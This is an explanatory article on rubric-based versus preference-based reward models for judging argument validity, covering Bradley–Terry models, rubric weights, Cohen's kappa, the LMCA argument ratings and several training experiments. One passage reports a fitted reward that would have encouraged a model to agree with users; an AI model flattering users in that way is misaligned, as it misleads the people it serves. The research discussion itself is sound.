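# Rubric-based and preference-based reward models for judging whether arguments are valid

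## Reward models, rubrics and what validity means

A reward model scores another model's outputs so that developers can train that model to score higher. Developers of language models rely on reward models where no program can check an answer directly. A program can run code against tests or check a sum, but it can't check an essay on free will this way, so the score has to come from human judgement in some form. To build a preference-based reward model, annotators compare pairs of answers and developers fit a model to their choices. Alternatively, someone writes a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model marks each answer against it.

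The choice between rubric-based and preference-based reward models matters most when the model is meant to judge a fact about the text, such as whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. People can like an invalid argument or dislike a valid one, and a reward model may track either their preferences or the argument's validity.

### What a reward model does in training

Researchers call the model under training the policy. One round of training goes roughly like this:

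1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt. In the experiments of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, it writes sixteen.
2. The reward model gives each answer a number.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly, so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less.

The round then repeats with new prompts. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward comes from a fixed environment, for example the points in a game. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, notes that here the reward model plays that part, and that developers control it. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. In the version that *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives, training maximises the average of

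reward(x, y) − λ · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The expression has no term for validity. If the reward model gives high scores to arguments that sound valid but aren't, training makes such arguments more common.

### Rewards from preferences

To collect preferences, developers show annotators a prompt with two answers, A and B, and ask which is better. The usual statistical model of these choices goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It assigns every answer a reward r and sets

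P(A beats B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, A has a 73% chance of winning, and if it is 2 higher, 88%.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training such a model as logistic regression on reward differences. For each pair in the data, developers compute the loss −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ), and they adjust the reward model to lower the average loss. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred answer 2 points below.

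The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward leaves them unchanged, and a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. A preference-based reward model can therefore rank one invalid argument above another without any point on its scale that separates valid from invalid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training fits the reward to human preferences, while the true reward stays unobserved. It adds that pooling many people's comparisons doesn't produce a neutral human preference, because the score depends on how the developers sampled and combined the judgements.

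### Rewards from rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues, most of whose work is on medical and scientific questions, attach a separate rubric to each prompt. Criterion j has a weight wⱼ. A verifier, meaning the model that applies the rubric, returns cⱼ = 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

R = ( w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ ) / ( w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ )

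Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. The experiments used weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

Suppose a rubric for arguments has four criteria: the conclusion follows from the premises (essential), the author states the premises openly (important), the text is concise (optional), and the author doesn't misdescribe the opposing view (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9, and an argument that meets every criterion except the essential one scores 1.9 / 2.9, or about 0.66. An invalid argument can therefore receive about two thirds of the reward, unless the rubric's writer gives validity a far larger weight or makes all the other points conditional on it.

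The rubric in that example is a yes/no checklist. A graded rubric instead gives a criterion several levels and describes what earns each. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded rubric for the dataset now known as LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). On its clarity scale, a text scores 1 if a reader can pin down its claims, 0.8 if it is mostly understandable but has real ambiguities, 0.5 if only its general direction is clear, and 0 if it is almost impossible to understand. The weighted-sum formula still applies, with cⱼ taking values between 0 and 1.

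A single overall rating uses no criteria. Gunjal and colleagues use this as a baseline, in which a language model reads the answer and returns one number from 1 to 10. They also test a hybrid, in which the verifier sees the whole list of criteria but returns only one overall number, so the model weighs the criteria itself instead of using weights fixed in advance. The LMCA rubric is a different kind of hybrid, in which raters score six described dimensions and then give an overall score.

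Preferences and rubrics can also be combined. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train one model to write rubrics and another to use them to choose between two answers. They reward both models when the choice matches a human preference label, so the rubrics are still judged by what people preferred. Quality scores are easy to convert into comparisons. *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks about arguments, takes arguments that already have scores, pairs each with another on the same topic, and counts the higher-scoring one as better. Converting comparisons back into scores with a fixed meaning is harder, because knowing which argument is better doesn't establish whether either is good enough.

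### Three things called validity

A semantic property is one that a text has because of what it says, whether or not readers like it. Self-contradiction is an example. Persuasiveness to undergraduates is not a semantic property, because it depends on the undergraduates. Word count isn't one either, because it doesn't depend on what the words mean. People use "validity" for at least three semantic properties, and a reward that suits one may suit another badly.

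In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. Every argument is either valid or not, and a valid argument can have false premises. Philosophers call an argument sound when it is valid and all its premises are true, as Maitzen (1998) does in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*. "All mammals lay eggs; whales are mammals; so whales lay eggs" is valid but unsound, because its first premise is false.

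The correctness of a written proof is a different property from validity, though the two are easily confused. A theorem of arithmetic cannot be false, so any argument that ends in one is valid under the definition above, even if every line in the middle is nonsense. Someone marking a proof wants to know whether each step follows from earlier steps by acceptable rules, and whether the proof leaves gaps. A correct final answer doesn't show either, so *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical reasoning, scores the written reasoning separately from the accuracy of the final answer.

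Most arguments about ethics or policy aren't strictly valid, and they don't need to be. It is more useful to assess their strength, meaning how strongly they support their conclusions. Under the LMCA rubric, a critique has strength p if it should cut confidence by a proportion p in someone who found the attacked claims compelling. For example, a critique of strength 0.5 should take such a person from certainty to even odds.

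Argument quality is broader than validity. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) uses a corpus in which experts rated 320 arguments as low, medium or high on fifteen dimensions. One dimension is emotional appeal, defined as making the audience open to the argument. Emotional appeal may be worth rewarding, but it has little to do with whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

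Readers may dislike valid arguments and like invalid ones. The whale argument is valid, but hardly anybody would prefer it to a sensible paragraph about whales. Many readers, particularly those who supported the policy, will accept this argument: "If the new policing policy works, crime will fall. Crime has fallen. So the policy works." It is invalid, because both premises could be true even if crime fell for some other reason. Annotators can make this kind of mistake when they label preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

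### Aunt Dahlia and the is/ought gap

LMCA provides an example in which the difference between a good argument and an attractive one is unusually clear. By August 2026, the dataset contained 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them, with 2,140 expert ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the dataset's subject matter as domains where people often contest the final answer but can still judge individual arguments.

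The position text in question attacks the is/ought gap, the thesis, usually credited to David Hume, that no claim about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. The attack is short:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the text, the argument is valid in the strict sense and has a moral conclusion, although both premises are descriptive, one about a person's beliefs and the other about whether those beliefs are true.

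According to Critiques 1 and 3, the argument is valid but doesn't cross the gap. The reason given in Critique 1 is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Critique 3 instead finds the problem in premise 2, "everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true". The argument works only if this premise implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which makes it a moral claim even though it doesn't look like one.

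Three of the dataset's creators, Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen, rated both critiques. Their scores, in that order, were:

| Dimension | Critique 1 | Critique 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality (how much the position depends on what the critique attacks) | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness (share of the critique that is true) | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
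| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

All three raters also agreed that neither critique contained any dead weight and that each stuck to a single issue.

Critique 1 fails because premise 1 only reports a belief. Someone who thinks there are no moral obligations can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in one. The premise contains the word "ought", but it doesn't assert that anybody ought to do anything. *Folk Moral Semantics, Moral Naturalism, and Moral Descriptivism* (2026) similarly distinguishes beliefs about what people ought to do from facts about those beliefs.

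The pair is useful because both critiques reach the same conclusion, so a reader who believes in the is/ought gap could agree with both. Critique 1 is as clear and central as critique 2, and it is shorter and easier to take in. A reward based on fluency or agreement with the conclusion would not easily separate them, but the raters put them at opposite ends of the scale. Still, the raters' scores measure a critique's strength and overall quality, and the LMCA rubric has no item for strict validity. Even the validity of inferences like Aunt Dahlia's is open to dispute, since Pigden (2026) argues that it depends on one's theory of truth.

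### Measuring agreement between raters

It is reassuring that three raters scored within 0.05 of one another, but one example proves little. To compare rubrics with preferences, researchers need to measure how often raters agree across many items. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can make raters seem much more reliable than they are when one label is much more common than the other.

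Suppose two raters label 100 arguments as valid or invalid. Each calls 90 valid and 10 invalid, and they give the same label on 86. That sounds like good agreement. Cohen's kappa (κ), a widely used correction for chance, works as follows:

1. Observed agreement is 86 / 100 = 0.86.
2. If the raters handed out their labels at random, at the same rates, both would say "valid" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both "invalid" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82.
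3. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance: (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is low here because the two raters mostly disagreed about which arguments were invalid. The totals imply that both raters called 83 arguments valid, and that of the 17 arguments at least one rater called invalid, both called only 3 invalid.

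The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed in 88% of cases on whether the dog was fit for breeding. Almost all the dogs were fit, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that both verdicts were about equally common but kept agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77.

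The low kappa may be unfair to the raters, who may both say "valid" most of the time because most of the arguments are valid. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the standing criticism that kappa gives no credit for such agreement. It's safest to look at kappa and the raw counts together.

This affects any comparison between rubric labels and preferences, because the same percentage agreement can give very different kappas. When annotators choose between two answers in random order, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is near 50%. Agreement of 86% then gives a kappa of 0.72, against 0.22 for the valid/invalid labels above. Basic kappa also covers only two raters and unordered labels. For more raters, missing ratings or graded scores, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for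 chance.

### What is in dispute

Supporters of rubrics and supporters of preferences part ways on three questions:

- Do rubrics remove annotator disagreement? Written levels might bring raters together on what a score means, or the raters might simply go on to disagree about which level an argument reaches.
- Can developers trust the verifier? A model that matches experts on a fixed set of arguments still has to hold up when a policy trains against it and produces whatever scores well.
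- Do the criteria have an objective answer? "Does the conclusion follow?" looks like a question with one, but "how strong is this objection?" may depend partly on who is judging.

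## The case for rubrics with described levels

An annotator can prefer one argument to another for many reasons, and a preference label doesn't record which. Supporters of rubrics therefore think preferences are a poor signal of validity. They would rather ask whether the conclusion follows, and describe in advance what each score requires.

### What a preference label leaves out

Suppose three annotators compare two arguments for the same conclusion. Argument A is valid but dull. Argument B is lively, but its conclusion doesn't follow. Ana and Ben agree about all of this: on a scale from 0 to 1, they give A 1 for validity and 0.2 for readability, and B 0 for validity and 0.8 for readability. Carla agrees about readability but misses the flaw in B, so she gives both arguments 1 for validity. Each annotator prefers the argument with the higher weighted total:

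| Annotator | Weight on validity | Weight on readability | Total for A | Total for B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | A |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | B |
| Carla | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | B |

Ana and Ben give opposite labels even though they don't disagree about any property of either text. Ben and Carla give the same label, but Ben saw the flaw and didn't much mind it, while Carla never saw it.

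*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as causal ambiguity. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the label, so the reward model can learn which properties decided the label, and how much each counted, only from patterns across many similar pairs. With enough data, it might recover the annotators' average weights quite well. But those weights reflect how Ana, Ben and Carla judge arguments, and no amount of data from them would make the reward measure validity alone.

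Developers could ask a narrower question, such as which argument is more valid. Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that this means collecting more data and maintaining a separate reward model for each criterion. He adds that developers may have to collect preferences again whenever their criteria change, whereas they can edit a rubric. Even with the narrower question, the reward has no threshold for validity.

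### What a described level fixes

A described level puts in writing both the question raters must answer and the threshold for the score. People with different tastes can then give the same score, as long as they read the description the same way. Several rules in the LMCA rubric work like this.

Suppose someone claims only that the single transferable vote resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post does, and a critic replies that the single transferable vote elects more extreme candidates. A rater who fears extreme candidates may find this reply powerful. But under the rubric, all raters should score its centrality 0, because the first person never claimed that the system was better overall.

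Raters can sometimes calculate a critique's centrality score. Suppose that, according to a position, X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and Z holds if either does. Z is then 75% likely. A critique that attacks only X would, if successful, lower this to 50%, a drop of one third, so its centrality is about 1/3.

Other rules keep the rater's prior knowledge, opinions and tastes from affecting the score. A rater who already knew an objection must judge it as if it were new. A critique that only reports that most philosophers reject dualism gets a strength of 0, even if the rater trusts philosophers' judgment. A dense but rigorous proof can get full marks for clarity even if the rater hates reading dense proofs.

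Written levels also make a score easier to dispute. Cooper and colleagues show how Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated the critique that Aunt Dahlia's first premise "already contains an 'ought'". The model gave it 0.9 overall, while the experts gave it almost nothing. Their scores matched on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue, but the model gave 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. To settle the disagreement, a reader can therefore check what the first premise asserts. If the model had only preferred this critique to another, the reader wouldn't know what to check.

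Some levels are harder to check. The rubric describes a critique of strength 0.5 as one that "substantially weakens" what it attacks. Two careful people could read that description the same way and still score the same critique 0.4 and 0.6.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Most of the LMCA dataset concerns questions that have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. Cooper and colleagues think it's possible to evaluate arguments on such questions anyway, and they hold that:

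- it is easier, meaning less contentious and less subjective, to evaluate arguments than conclusions;
- it is easier still when the argument comes with its context, that is, the claims and considerations it responds to;
- it is sometimes easier to evaluate an argument on one dimension, such as centrality, than as a whole.

They also hold that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions.

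Their example is a conversation in which Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob replies. Bob could appeal to the trolley problem, where many people's intuitions about an act seem to depend on more than its consequences, or he could say that utilitarianism has trouble with infinite amounts of utility. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both replies are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them, that the trolley reply is more central, and that the infinity reply is easier to make watertight. They can also agree that the infinity reply becomes almost irrelevant if Alice said she was only considering finite cases, but making that judgement requires knowing what she said.

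Cooper and colleagues admit that they can't easily justify these theses in theory. They point out that philosophers have settled few large debates, but that both sides often consider the same arguments important, and that textbooks mainly teach arguments. This is only modest support, because two philosophers can agree that an argument belongs in a textbook and disagree about whether it works. A case from their own ratings is better evidence, because raters with opposite views on a critique's conclusion largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

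The advantage disappears when the argument is little more than its conclusion. If a position depends entirely on God's existence and the critique just denies it, the rater has to take a side on whether God exists to score the critique's strength and correctness.

Splitting a judgement into dimensions can also create new ambiguity. For example, a critique might correctly claim that approval voting (where voters may approve as many candidates as they like) fails some criterion, but wrongly claim that the criterion is extremely important. One rater takes the target to be approval voting as a whole, and gives centrality 1 and strength 0.1. Another takes the target to be the narrow claim about the criterion, and gives centrality 0.1 and strength 1. Both think the critique does the same small amount of damage, and both pairs of scores multiply to 0.1. Cooper and colleagues found this so common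 that they stopped trying to resolve disagreements about the two scores separately and looked only at the product. They kept both scores in the rubric because the split still helped raters think and understand one another. This fits the word "sometimes" in their thesis, but it also means that adding criteria doesn't necessarily increase agreement.

### Evidence from training with rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. For each prompt, a stronger model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 yes/no criteria from a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini then checked the trained model's answers against the rubric. They compared this method with the plain 1-to-10 rating and with a version of that rating in which the judge also saw the reference answer. They didn't train against a preference-based reward model, so their results can't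 show that rubrics beat one.

The best rubric method improved on the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test made of clinical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains from the latest version of the paper; in July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues reported 28% on a 1,000-prompt sample of HealthBench. HealthBench probably favours models trained on rubrics because it scores answers with rubrics written by physicians, a problem GPQA-Diamond doesn't have.

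A further experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. It helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

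Grading with only a rubric worked about as well as grading with only a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the reference-based rating, but a gap of 0.3 points hardly supports that claim. Using both gave a further gain of about 4 points, so the rubric seems to add something beyond the expert knowledge in the reference.

Two findings weaken these results as evidence for written levels and weights. The best method overall was the hybrid that leaves the weighing to the verifier. In a separate test, the score was slightly higher without importance labels on the criteria (38.8%) than with them (37.2%).

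Gunjal and colleagues also tried using one fixed list of general criteria, such as being correct and concise, for every prompt, and it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. "Does the conclusion follow?" is a general criterion too, so a verifier judging validity might need a more specific one, such as "doesn't infer that the policy worked merely because crime fell".

For a comparison with preference-based reward models, the best evidence comes from Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They started from 130,000 instructions that real users had given to chatbots. For each instruction:

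1. Small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, listed the ways in which an answer could fail. The list became a checklist of yes/no questions, with weights from 0 to 100.
2. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers.
3. The larger model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every question, 25 times over, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check a requirement exactly, they averaged in its result too.
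4. The answer with the higher weighted score became the "chosen" one and the other the "rejected" one.

They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and trained the policy with direct preference optimisation, which makes chosen answers more probable and rejected ones less probable.

For the baselines, other scorers picked the chosen answer. Two were preference-based reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Another was the same 72B model giving a plain rating from 0 to 100 without a checklist. None of these scorers compared the answers with a reference answer. Higher is better throughout:

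| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Plain rating | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average) | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (overall) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

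The checklist was the only signal that improved the model on all five tests, and it clearly beat the plain rating from the same judge. The paper's title is still too strong. Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, where it still led after a correction for answer length (41.5 against 37.1). For the most part, each signal did best on the tests that resemble it. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench check whether an answer meets stated requirements, as a checklist does, while the other two count wins over another model's answers.

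The FollowBench results by constraint type are more relevant to semantic properties. On constraints about content, as opposed to format or style, the model met all requirements 60.0% of the time before training. Training with checklists raised this to 66.4%, while training with Skywork, a preference-based reward model, lowered it to 52.8%.

Viswanathan and colleagues also ran the scorers on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with preference labels. In its reasoning category, Skywork picked the preferred answer 98.1% of the time and the checklist 88.5%. The checklist was worse at predicting preferences, even though models trained with it did better on the constraint tests. Someone who only wants to know which of two pieces of reasoning is better might reasonably choose Skywork based on these numbers.

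Neither training experiment used described levels. Gunjal and colleagues used yes/no criteria, and Viswanathan and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100 on each question without describing what a 40 or a 70 means. Neither group trained a model on the validity of arguments. The results support breaking a judgement into explicit criteria, but the case for describing the levels rests mostly on the reasoning above.

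### The rubric's author has preferences too

Somebody has to choose a rubric's criteria and weights, so critics can say that it only replaces the annotators' preferences with the author's. This is true of the LMCA rubric, and other sensible people would have written different rules. For example, a critique that is nine tenths wrong arguments and one tenth a correct one generally gets the same strength times centrality as the correct argument would alone, but loses marks elsewhere. A critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position should score very low.

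Supporters reply that at least anyone can read these rules, object to them and change them. For example, in *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, 89 of which they used in their experiments. They then asked the model they were about to train to rank answers in line with the constitution, and fitted weights to the criteria so that the weighted sum predicted its rankings.

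For one of their three models, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy came out positive, so the reward would have encouraged the model to agree with users, which the constitution discourages. The researchers could see the weight, so they replaced it with a penalty. They tested the trained models by having them rate the same text after a user said they liked it and after a user said they disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models. It also shrank for arguments, although the models were trained on poems and mathematical solutions.

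A preference-based reward model could have learned the same bias, and nobody would have found it by reading the model's parameters. But Gaebler and colleagues warn that developers can't directly control behaviour the rubric leaves out. They also accept that an interpretable reward doesn't determine whose priorities a model should follow. If whoever writes a rubric for arguments cares too little about validity, the weights will still be wrong after they are published, although others will be able to object to them.

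### Three claims about disagreement

Supporters of rubrics sometimes conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that rubrics reduce disagreement between raters, that any remaining disagreement is rater error, and that a verifier trained on rubric scores doesn't inherit that error.

The most plausible of the three claims is that rubrics reduce disagreement. Written levels would stop Ana and Ben from disagreeing merely because they weight validity differently. Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments instead of conclusions can reduce subjectivity "substantially but cannot fully eliminate it". However, they compared arguments with conclusions, and to isolate the rubric's effect they would have needed raters to judge the same arguments without one. A badly chosen rule can also increase agreement by leading raters to the same wrong score.

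Some of the remaining disagreement is error, but probably not all of it. Cooper and colleagues found that large differences in correctness often arose because somebody had misjudged by eye what share of a critique was true, and raters usually resolved these easily. Other differences don't come from mistakes. For example, one critique of the position that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find such views intuitive, but there are well-known arguments against them. A rater who takes the critique at face value will rate its strength fairly high, and one who considers the known counterarguments will rate it lower. Both ratings are consistent with the rubric, which didn't specify how much background knowledge to assume. In the middle of the strength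 scale, raters sometimes discussed a difference of less than 0.3 and found no concrete reason for it.

Gaebler and colleagues provide some support for the claim about verifiers. They compared rubrics with neural reward models fitted to preference labels. In a job recommendation task, they flipped a growing share of the labels to favour gender stereotypes. Models trained against the neural rewards picked up the bias, while those trained against rubric rewards changed little. The rubric had an item for whether comparable people were treated differently, but none for which gender benefited, so the rubric-based reward model had little means of learning to favour stereotypes.

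Described levels protect against bias in preference labels. A verifier trained on rubric scores also learns the raters' individual standards and biases. If half the raters give an argument 0.2 and half give it 0.8, a verifier trained to minimise squared error will tend towards 0.5, a score that nobody gave. Using a single rater hides the problem without solving it. Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique in LMCA, so a verifier trained on the dataset would learn mostly her thresholds.

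*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an attempt to train such a verifier. Fine-tuning on the expert ratings brought a model's scores closer to the experts' on critiques it hadn't seen. The improvement remained when the researchers rewrote the critiques, so the model hadn't merely learned to recognise a writing style. Most of the gain came from identifying low-quality critiques, often written by models, and experts probably disagree least about these. Another limitation is that the researchers measured success by agreement with the experts, so a verifier that had learned the experts' shared mistakes would score well. Ratings from experts who didn't contribute to the training data would be a better test.

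## The case for pairwise preferences

Whoever writes a rubric has to spell out what makes an argument good before raters score anything. Supporters of pairwise preferences doubt that experts can do this for complicated work. They also think people are better at comparing two texts than at placing one on a scale. If they are right, a rubric leaves out much of what experts know and requires raters to express the rest as scores, which they find difficult.

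### Comparing instead of scoring

In comparative judgement, judges see two items at a time and choose the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), worked out an early version of the model. He supposed that an item, such as a sample of handwriting, makes a slightly different impression on a judge each time. These impressions vary around a typical value, which is the item's position on the scale. Sample A beats sample B whenever A happens to make the better impression. If impressions of the two samples are independent and both have standard deviation σ, then

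S(A) − S(B) = √2 · σ · x

S(A) and S(B) are the two positions, and x is the point on a standard normal curve where the area to the left equals the share of comparisons A wins. If A wins half the comparisons, x is 0 and the positions are equal. If A wins 76%, x is about 0.71 and A lies one σ above B. The Bradley–Terry model works in much the same way but uses a logistic curve.

The method needs judges to be somewhat inconsistent. If A always beat B, the data would show which sample was better but not by how much.

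Supporters usually trace to Thurstone the claim that people compare more reliably than they rate, and one of his remarks suggests why this might be true. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both samples. If the judge scores them on different days, the change of mood alters the gap between the scores, but in a side-by-side comparison it largely cancels out. In the full version of his law, the difference between two impressions has variance

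σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2r · σ(A) · σ(B)

where r is the correlation between them. If both standard deviations are 1, the variance is 2 when r is 0 and only 1 when r is 0.5. The same reasoning applies to a rater who is always strict. Thurstone also described an effect in the other direction, in which a very fine sample makes its neighbour look worse than it is, but he expected this to be slight for complicated items.

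*Comparative judgement for assessment* (Pollitt, 2012) recommends pairwise comparison for educational assessment, and notes that scoring students' work is little more than two centuries old and arose mainly to cope with growing numbers of graduates. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports a trial in which 23 teachers and examiners ranked 564 geography essays. Comparing every essay with every other would have taken 158,766 judgements, so the trial used an adaptive design, which chooses new pairs based on earlier results. The ranking had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean no measurement error.

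That figure is very high, although choosing pairs adaptively may inflate it. It shows only that the judges' choices fit a stable ranking, which they would also do if all the judges preferred longer essays.

### Qualities missing from the list

The other argument for pairwise preferences is that rubrics leave out relevant criteria. Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that any list of criteria for an essay is a sample from a much larger pool. Published lists commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he had collected more than 50 from such lists, and his collection still wasn't complete. An essay whose main merit lies outside the chosen criteria will get the wrong score.

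Sadler describes university teachers who find some work brilliant even though it doesn't excel on every criterion, and other work mediocre even though it does well on all of them. They can't always name the quality missing from the criteria, and even when they can, they aren't supposed to use it, because students were promised that only the listed criteria would count. Many teachers respond by adjusting the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they had already settled on. A verifier trained on scores like these would learn a breakdown that the raters made up after deciding the grade.

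He proposes a demanding test for a list of criteria, which is to look for outstanding work that doesn't excel on all of them and for work that is strong on all of them but isn't good. The list is sufficient only if neither search finds anything. Developers could run the same test on a rubric for arguments.

Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, and he doesn't estimate how often these problems occur. His argument also supports overall judgements of any kind, not just comparisons. A plain rating from 1 to 10 is an overall judgement, and it worked less well than a rubric in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. Sadler's argument supports preferences over ratings only if comparing is more reliable than rating.

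Sadler's argument applies much better to argument strength and overall quality than to validity. Sadler excludes tasks where the criteria fully define quality, such as designing a technical solution that only has to work, run efficiently and cope with difficult cases. Strict validity seems to belong with these tasks, because its definition leaves no further quality for an expert to recognise. Tacit skill can still help in detecting invalidity, since an expert may sense that an inference is wrong before being able to say why.

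### Lawyers using both methods

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, provide the most direct comparison of the two methods. Neither method can serve as the standard for judging the other, so they produced answers that were meant to differ in quality and checked which method recovered the intended order:

1. They took 30 tasks from a private collection made by Harvey, a legal AI company. One task was to draft counterarguments to a summary judgment brief. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria that added points for good features or deducted them for faults.
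2. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers. The prompt set six qualities to the chosen level: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take positions, and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level.
3. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, received the tasks in random order. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three possible pairs. The lawyers alternated between methods from task to task, and they couldn't declare a tie in a comparison.

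This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. The preferences recovered the intended order much better and took less than half the time:

| Measure | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often the higher-level answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first two differences exclude zero. In the second row, a win under the rubric means a higher total score, and a tied score counts as half a win.

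### Why pooling widens the gap

The correlations (0.908 against 0.150) and the win rates (66.9% against 54.2%) describe the same judgements, but the gap between the correlations looks much larger, partly because the two measures use different scales. Guessing gives a win rate of 50% on a scale from 0 to 100%, and a correlation of 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. On the correlation's scale, the win rates would be 0.34 and 0.08.

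The rest comes mainly from pooling the judgements. The win rate counts them individually, but Yang and colleagues calculate the correlation after combining all the lawyers' judgements on a task into one ranking of the three levels. A perfect ranking gives a correlation of 1, swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1.

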